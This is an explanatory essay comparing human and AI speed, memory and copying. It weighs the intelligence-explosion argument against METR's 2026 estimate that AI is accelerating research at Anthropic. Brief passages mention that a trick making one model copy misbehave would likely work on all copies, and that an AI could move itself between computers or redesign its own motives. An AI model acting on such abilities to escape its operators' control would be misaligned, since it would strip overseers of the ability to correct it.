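A language model's output is easier to measure than the brain's arithmetic. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, and listeners can comfortably follow a talk at 160 (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 2,250 words a minute.

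Large projects in 2026 produced text much faster than this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model produced a billion tokens in roughly a week, an average of about 1,650 a second, or the equivalent of 33 streams of text at 50 tokens a second each.

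| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 |
| Adult reading non-fiction | 238 |
| One model at 50 tokens a second | about 2,250 |
| Claude Mythos Preview's total output on AES, 2026 | about 74,000 |

These figures compare writing speeds, which are only a rough guide to thinking speeds. A language model writes out much of its reasoning, including failed attempts, whereas a mathematician may think for an hour and write one line. The amount of text still matters to anyone supervising the work, because one person reading full-time at 238 words a minute would need about 26 years to read everything the model wrote in that week.

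### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, also measured human speed in units of information, and estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one possibility out of about a thousand. They generally work out how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys.

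The first example is a typist working at 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, which gives about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves the cube from memory. One record holder took 12.78 seconds and spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the contestant took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds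 took in about 18 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the cube solver's rate was "incredibly slow". The article compares it with old dial-up internet connections, which carried up to about 50,000 bits per second.

Some of the other results Zheng and Meister list are well above 10 bits per second, including 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the senses deliver far more. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second.

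The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Xie and Alanwar report a fuller objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who say that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. However, Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and called the argument there "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) makes the related point that the figure covers only choices that change the outcome of a given task, and that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body, lower-level neural control and sensory feedback.

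The method is also difficult to use for a comparison with AI because it counts the information in an answer and ignores the work that went into it. A chess player with 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits by choosing one, whether the choice takes a second or twenty minutes. Zheng and Meister do have separate evidence that conscious thought is slow, since even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

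The same measure applies roughly to a language model. A token of English is about four characters long, so 50 tokens a second carry about 200 bits, or 20 times the human rate. The AES project would run at about 6,600 bits per second if its mathematics and code were as predictable as ordinary English. Zheng and Meister expected future machines to have "cognition at kilobits/s", and a group of agents arguably works at that rate already. For a single model writing a single text, though, 20 is a much better estimate of the speedup than ten million.

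### HAWK

The time a machine takes to finish a real job is a better guide to its speed than words or bits. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check that a message comes from its sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on it in 60 hours of work, for about $100,000.

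HAWK's security rests on a hard problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they had not shown whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Several copies of the model read the published research, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The Anthropic researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

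For the smallest version of the scheme, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security requires doubling the key size. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that this makes HAWK much harder to justify, because its entire purpose was to be more efficient than the alternatives.

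Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio does not measure how much faster the model thinks than a cryptographer. The reviewers presumably had other work during those two years, and Anthropic does not say how many hours they spent on HAWK. The model could also build on everything they had published. On the other hand, the reviewers never found the attack, so nobody knows how long they would have needed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* adds that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Quick and patient searching is especially valuable on such a problem, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that need a new theory.

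### Amdahl's law

The attack on HAWK was also quick to check, because the model wrote code that carries out the whole attack in a few hours against a weakened challenge version of the scheme. The AES attack was harder to confirm because it requires far more computation than anyone could perform. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Even if the model had found it instantly, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of about five.

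Amdahl's law gives the general rule. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any project in which only some of the work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a biology project takes nine months of thinking and one month of growing cells in a laboratory, so p is 0.9. If an AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the nine months shrink to under seven hours, but the cells still take a month. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 10.

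Once thinking is 1,000 times faster, a project's overall speedup depends much more on how much of the work is thinking than on exactly how fast the thinking is. At that speed, a project that is 50% thinking runs about twice as fast, and one that is 99% thinking runs about 91 times as fast. Whether machines think a thousand or a million times faster than people therefore makes little difference to most laboratory work, but it makes a large difference to mathematics or programming if a computer can also do the checking.

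The law assumes that the slow part of the project stays the same, but faster thinking may shorten it. A good planner can run several experiments at once, or design one that makes three others unnecessary. Checking can also speed up. Genewein and colleagues mention that many of the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI's model produced in 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. If the AES attack had come with such a proof, the two researchers might have saved much of their month. Clinical trials are harder to shorten, because a trial of whether a drug prevents strokes over five years has to last about five years.

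## What do larger memory and exact copying add?

A computer could outdo a person even without thinking faster, by knowing more, keeping more in mind at once, or working as hundreds of identical copies. Memory is easiest to compare in three parts: long-term storage, working memory (what a mind can hold and use at one moment) and learning from new experience. Today's AI systems are far ahead of people on working memory and behind them on learning from experience. Whether they are ahead on long-term storage depends on what one counts.

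### Long-term storage

The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate of how much people remember. For *How Much do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), he used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted, and people who had never seen the material were often tested too, to measure how many answers could be guessed (Merkle, 1988, *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*). Dividing the information retained by the study time gave about two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone learning for 16 hours a day over 70 years would retain about 3 billion bits. Landauer's figure is usually rounded to 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

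Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that Landauer's other methods gave the same order of magnitude. They estimate that an adult's knowledge of English is about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it the meanings of words. To learn that much in 18 years, a child would have to learn almost 2,000 bits a day.

The brain's hardware suggests a much larger capacity. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, which helps form memories, to find places where one nerve fibre makes two connections, or synapses, with the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so a difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. The 17 pairs they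 compared were nearly identical in size, although synapses in general varied by a factor of 60. That range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and so about 26 strengths, which means each synapse could store about 4.7 bits.

If each human synapse stores 4.7 bits, a brain with 10^14 synapses could store 4.7 × 10^14 bits. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* estimates 10^15 bits, assuming ten times as many synapses and allowing for tenfold redundancy.

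These totals are hundreds of thousands of times Landauer's, mainly because they measure storage capacity, while he estimated how much people remember. He drew this distinction in answer to critics in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). A synapse count also assumes that all the stored information can be retrieved. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that only an ideal observer could read every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons. Landauer's figure does leave some things out, including skills such as riding a bicycle.

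Researchers can measure a language model's capacity by experiment. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the performance grid) trained models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better only by memorising them. As they added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity by only about a tenth.

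A model with a trillion parameters would therefore hold about 3.6 × 10^12 bits.

| What is counted | Bits | Equivalent storage |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.5 megabytes |
| What a person retains over a lifetime (Landauer) | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| A model with a trillion parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 × 10^12 | 450 gigabytes |
| A brain with 10^14 synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |

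The brain has about 130 times the raw storage capacity of the model, but the model can store about 3,600 times as much as a person can recall. The model's capacity is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and other methods give lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for facts. Even at 0.8 bits, the model would hold 800 times Landauer's figure for human recall.

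The comparison with Landauer is still slightly unfair to people, because a model may have stored a fact without being able to produce it when asked. But an advantage of several hundred times leaves a lot of room for error, and it fits what users see. One chatbot can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Japan, while no person knows all three as well as a specialist in each. Recall matters more than storage for most practical purposes, and the model is ahead on recall.

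A model can store very little of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit per 500 tokens. This limit seems useful. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns and kept less of each example.

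### Working memory

Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* uses multiplying 24 by 17 without paper as an example of a task that depends on working memory. People can hold only a few items in working memory at once, about seven in the classic experiments, but they can fit in more by grouping them. For example, the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 become one item for anyone who reads them as the year the Second World War ended.

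*One Minute Every Moment* uses the memory athlete Andrea Muzii to estimate the capacity of working memory in bits. Muzii memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes, which is about 2,000 bits. This estimate is probably too high for working memory alone, because memory athletes train to use long-term memory as well.

The nearest equivalent in a language model is the context window, which in some commercial models has held a million tokens since 2024. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, or 4 million bits, which is 2,000 times Muzii's total. An adult would need about 52 hours to read that much. With all of that text in its context window, a model could detect that a witness statement on page 40 contradicts an invoice on page 1,900. A lawyer would need to have made a note of the statement to catch the contradiction.

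Models use some parts of this space better than others. Tests in 2023 found that they often missed facts in the middle of a long text that they could find near the beginning or end. Later models became very good at finding a single planted sentence, but in tests up to 2025 they still did worse when an answer depended on many details scattered through the text. Long contexts also require a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

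A small working memory may have advantages too. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world and useful abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A general who can't follow ten thousand soldiers has to think in terms of flanks and supply lines, which a machine that could follow every soldier might never learn to do. They reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

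### Learning from experience

People are clearly better than language models at learning on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, even as people use it. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant on Monday that a client hates phone calls. The assistant can use this on Friday only if the conversation is still in its context window or another program has saved a note and retrieves it at the right moment. A human assistant remembers it without such help, and over a year also learns many things that nobody thought to write down.

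Saved notes work well for facts like the client's preference but less well for skills, for the same reason that reading about cycling doesn't teach anyone to ride. To give a model a new skill, developers usually have to train it further, which takes prepared examples and can damage what it already knows. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls the capacity to grow and develop a "stark contrast" between present AI systems and animals, which change gradually with their own experiences.

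GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests because of how developers build these systems. More parameters or a longer context window would not on their own give the model this ability.

### Copies that share what they learn

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. A trained model is a file, so it can be copied with all its abilities. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer in under three minutes. An operator can also save an agent's state partway through a job, including everything in its context window, and start several copies from that point. One copy could try a risky repair to a program while another tries a safer one, and the operator could keep whichever worked.

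Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that another advantage of copies is that they can pool what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies start with the same weights and each studies different medical records. Each copy calculates how every weight should change to reduce its own errors. A program averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each learns from all the records. Developers already train large models in much the same way, with many chips working on different parts of the data.

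This works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. Two brains have no such matching connections, so people have to put what they know into words. Zheng and Meister list speech at 39 bits a second, and at that rate, reciting the 3.6 × 10^12 bits in a trillion-parameter model would take about 2,900 years. This estimate exaggerates the handicap, because a good teacher can leave most of the detail for the student to work out. Still, speech is slow enough that a profession needs years to pass on what one member has learned.

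Sharing records of experience has limits even for machines. Genewein and colleagues warn that observing another agent's behaviour may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug because of a blood test that the record doesn't include. A system trained on the record might learn to prescribe the drug without ordering the test.

Agents working in 2026 generally don't pool their weights either. The copies of Claude that attacked HAWK exchanged written messages as human colleagues would, but faster. So far, Hinton's point is a better description of how developers train models than of how teams of agents cooperate.

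### The search by 950 agents

A biological search in 2026 shows what copying can do without any pooling of weights. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search DNA databases for 21 hours. That is roughly 20,000 agent-hours, which would have taken one agent about two years and three months of running day and night. The single agent would have been just as capable and fast, so the whole difference in time comes from copying.

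Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biotechnologists use them widely. The agents surveyed the DNA around the genes for these enzymes, in data covering 1.9 billion protein clusters. Conventional programs can search that much data, but only for features someone has listed in advance, and an expert who could notice something unexpected can't read it all.

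The agents' top candidates included a new family of these enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Records of the agents' work show that Claude found the family by examining the DNA sequences directly and recognising the odd repeats.

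Anthropic said in its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its scientists had given "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. He told Hunt that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude while using it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years.

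Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, the agents independently found something that specialists had considered worth years of study, which is impressive even if the specialists were first. The search is much weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising direction for itself if Mestre is right about the guidance, but it would still be good evidence that copies can get through a very large amount of data in a day. The Copenhagen team's four years are not comparable to the search's 21 hours, because the team also studied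 the enzymes. When Anthropic announced the system, nobody at the company knew what it does. Finding out requires laboratory work, which people there still do by hand.

### Other digital advantages

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with more or faster compute. Four are faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory and exact copying. The fifth is high-bandwidth sharing of experience, including the averaged weight changes that Hinton describes. The sixth is substrate independence, which means an AI can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running. It could switch to better hardware as soon as any became available, or spread its parts over several machines. An operator could also suspend it for the decades of a long space flight and restart it on arrival.

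Better computers help people too, but Genewein and colleagues expect them to help AI more, widening the gap as hardware improves. A faster computer gives any biologist quicker results, but an AI biologist can also think faster and run more copies of itself.

An earlier list, published by the researcher Kaj Sotala in 2012, includes many of the same advantages but focuses less on hardware. Sotala included the ability to redesign one's own algorithms and motives, and freedom from human biases. He also expected copies with the same goals to cooperate better than people, who have careers and reputations to protect. Today's models fit his list only partly, because they learn from human writing and pick up some human biases from it.

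### The costs of being identical

Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a bridge design. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If the reviewers are copies with exactly the same blind spot, the chance is still 30%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because models choose their words partly at random and each copy may read different material. In the HAWK project, for example, one copy dismissed an idea that another copy got to work.

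The DNA search probably had a blind spot of this kind. Yoon and colleagues traced Claude's recognition of the repeats to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. All 950 agents had those signals, so any of them might have noticed the new family. But if the model has no signal for some other kind of oddity, all 950 could have missed it. The copies would also share any security flaw, so a trick that makes one misbehave would probably work on the rest.

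Large groups also have to coordinate. A group of 950 agents has about 450,000 possible pairs, far too many for everyone to consult everyone else. If each agent wrote a 500-token report, reading the other 949 would take up nearly half of a million-token context window. Some agents can summarise the work of others, as managers do in companies, but each summary leaves out details that may matter. Searching a database requires much less coordination because agents can examine different parts of the data separately. Designing an aircraft is harder to divide because a heavier engine requires changes to the wing.

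Copying a model costs very little, but each copy takes computation to run, so a team of 950 agents needs roughly 950 times the computation of one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four a year. If it falls by a factor of four, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about $4,000 in four years.

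## Would these advantages carry AI from human level to far beyond it?

Speed, memory and copying let an AI do more work than a person, but they don't show that AI will keep getting more intelligent after it reaches human level. The best-known reason to expect further gains in intelligence is that AI could take over the work of improving AI.

### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument of 1965 has four steps:

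1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A machine might beat every human engineer and still be unable to design anything better than itself, in which case the process would stop.

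The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
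4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machine. Chalmers used "soon" loosely, to mean within decades.

The argument depends most on its third premise. That premise relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose a team builds a machine 10% more intelligent than itself. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and the 50th machine in the series will be 117 times as intelligent as the team. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no machine in the series will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the team.

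### How long each step takes

The thesis concerns the size of each step and leaves open how long the step takes. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The total time in months is:

12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + ... = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40

Any number of doublings therefore fits within 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the total time grows without limit and growth keeps slowing.

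| Length of each doubling | 5 doublings (32 times the ability) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the one before | 33 months | 39 months | just under 40 months |
| Same as the one before | 60 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| 110% of the one before | 73 months | 191 months | 687 months |

The percentage depends on how much faster a more able AI does research and how much harder the next improvement is. If an AI with twice the ability does research twice as fast, and the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much work as the last, that doubling takes 70% as long (1.4/2). If it needs 2.2 times as much work, it takes 110% as long. Progress can therefore slow down even if design ability grows in full proportion to intelligence, as Chalmers supposed.

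No real process could follow the 70% series to the end, because the 50th doubling would take less than a second. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. They say nobody knows at what point that would happen in AI research, which AI has only begun to automate.

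### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research usually gets harder as a field advances, because people find the easy ideas first. Computer chips are a standard example. Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. He concludes that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it.

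The chip figures can also support the other side. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If the number of researchers had also doubled each time, each doubling in density would have taken about 57% as long as the one before (1.15/2). The number of human researchers can't grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might, since better chips and software let a company run more copies. This argument is incomplete because chip designers also needed factories and experiments, and the difficulty of finding improvements may rise faster in AI than it did in chips.

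### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that a mind is intelligent only in relation to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive a few days. Most of what people can do comes from civilisation, including language, books, tools and other people. In Chollet's view, no single human brain has designed anything as intelligent as itself, so a machine slightly cleverer than one person would have no special ability to do so. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, but he thinks it does so at a roughly steady pace, even as the number of scientists grows.

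Chollet seems right that a lone machine would achieve little, but AI systems don't have to start in isolation. The copies of Claude that attacked HAWK had read the published research and could run experiments and write to each other, so they already had much of the environment that human researchers rely on. A company that can run a million copies has something closer to a civilisation of researchers than to a single clever one. It is still unclear whether such a group would improve itself faster than human science does, which depends partly on what the researchers need besides thinking.

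### Experiments and unpredictable problems

AI researchers need ideas, but they also need compute to test them. If an AI thinks of a better way to train large models, someone has to train a large model to find out whether it works, which can take weeks on thousands of chips. As thinking gets faster, these experiments take up a larger share of the total time, so further gains in thinking speed help less and less (Amdahl's law). Some improvements may also work only at a larger scale than anyone has tried. An AI could reduce the problem by choosing its experiments better or testing ideas on small models first, but any new data centres it needed would still have to be built.

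Some problems would also remain unsolvable at any level of intelligence. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin a forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow even faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superintelligence could get closer to that limit than people do, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain on a given day months ahead.

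Genewein and colleagues accept that physics and the theory of computation would limit any superintelligence, and say it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. These limits don't rule out superintelligence, because people face the same limits and are often well short of them. Unpredictability would stop an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI were like forecasting next year's weather. The past decade suggests it isn't, since researchers have been able to predict fairly well how much a model improves with more compute.

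### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Until recently this debate had little direct evidence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

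The published figure relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about two years of progress at the old rate each year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

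METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI development. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

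A main weakness of the finding is that it covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

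Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other developers. The futurist Ramez Naam has complained that this makes the finding impossible to check. METR's independence makes the result more credible than a company's own announcement, but METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

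Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the published scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. Including internal models makes that explanation hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that there was one jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, part of the apparent doubling happened only once, and forecasters who assume it will continue will overestimate future progress.

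### From faster progress to an explosion

A doubling of the pace of progress implies that the people doing the research are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the hidden evidence.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two have contributed equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires about four to nine times as much research work, the square of the increase. Ideas have also become harder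 to find during the faster months, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

In the same calculation, returns diminish so strongly that researchers working ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. An explosion would require AI's contribution to keep growing fast enough to overcome this.

Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, divides it into three links in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI provides more research work, more research work raises total research effort (including experiments), and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the third slightly stronger. For the second link, the doubling of progress rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, in which extra researchers would make almost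 no difference until compute also grew faster. Compute could still become a bottleneck later.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but that it "still could go either way". He also expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback never became strong enough to keep it accelerating. METR's result shows that AI can shorten the time to the next improvement, but one change of pace isn't enough to tell whether each later doubling will take 70% or 110% as long as the one before (see the table above).

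### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think superintelligence is the wrong way to frame the future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because a hospital or a bank has to test a new system, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

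They also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People have become far more powerful than their ancestors because they have better tools, not better brains, and AI is another such tool. They expected few real tasks to be like chess, where a machine can far outperform people. For instance, they expected AI to be no better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

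AI's results in mathematics in 2026 count against the claim about chess-like tasks. Proving theorems is one of the most demanding things people do, and AI has gone well beyond human ability at it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a proof, like a chess game, has fixed rules and a clear result, while most jobs have neither.

Data from inside AI companies gives them some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular projections with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Projections based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. This is compatible with METR's finding, because Naam's figures concern messy, real work while METR measured well-specified tasks.

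Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and banks, but it is much weaker for AI companies. Their staff can adopt a new model within days, with no regulator or patient to wait for, and an intelligence explosion would not at first require AI to spread beyond these companies. A few of them could therefore develop extremely capable systems while most other organizations were still learning to use older ones. Even a superintelligence would need time to build factories or run clinical trials, so "normal technology" may describe AI's spread better than its development.

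### Forecasts after the METR report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that early progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts had barely changed in August 2026.

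The METR report sharply changed some forecasts of AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, AI reaches that level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

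| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

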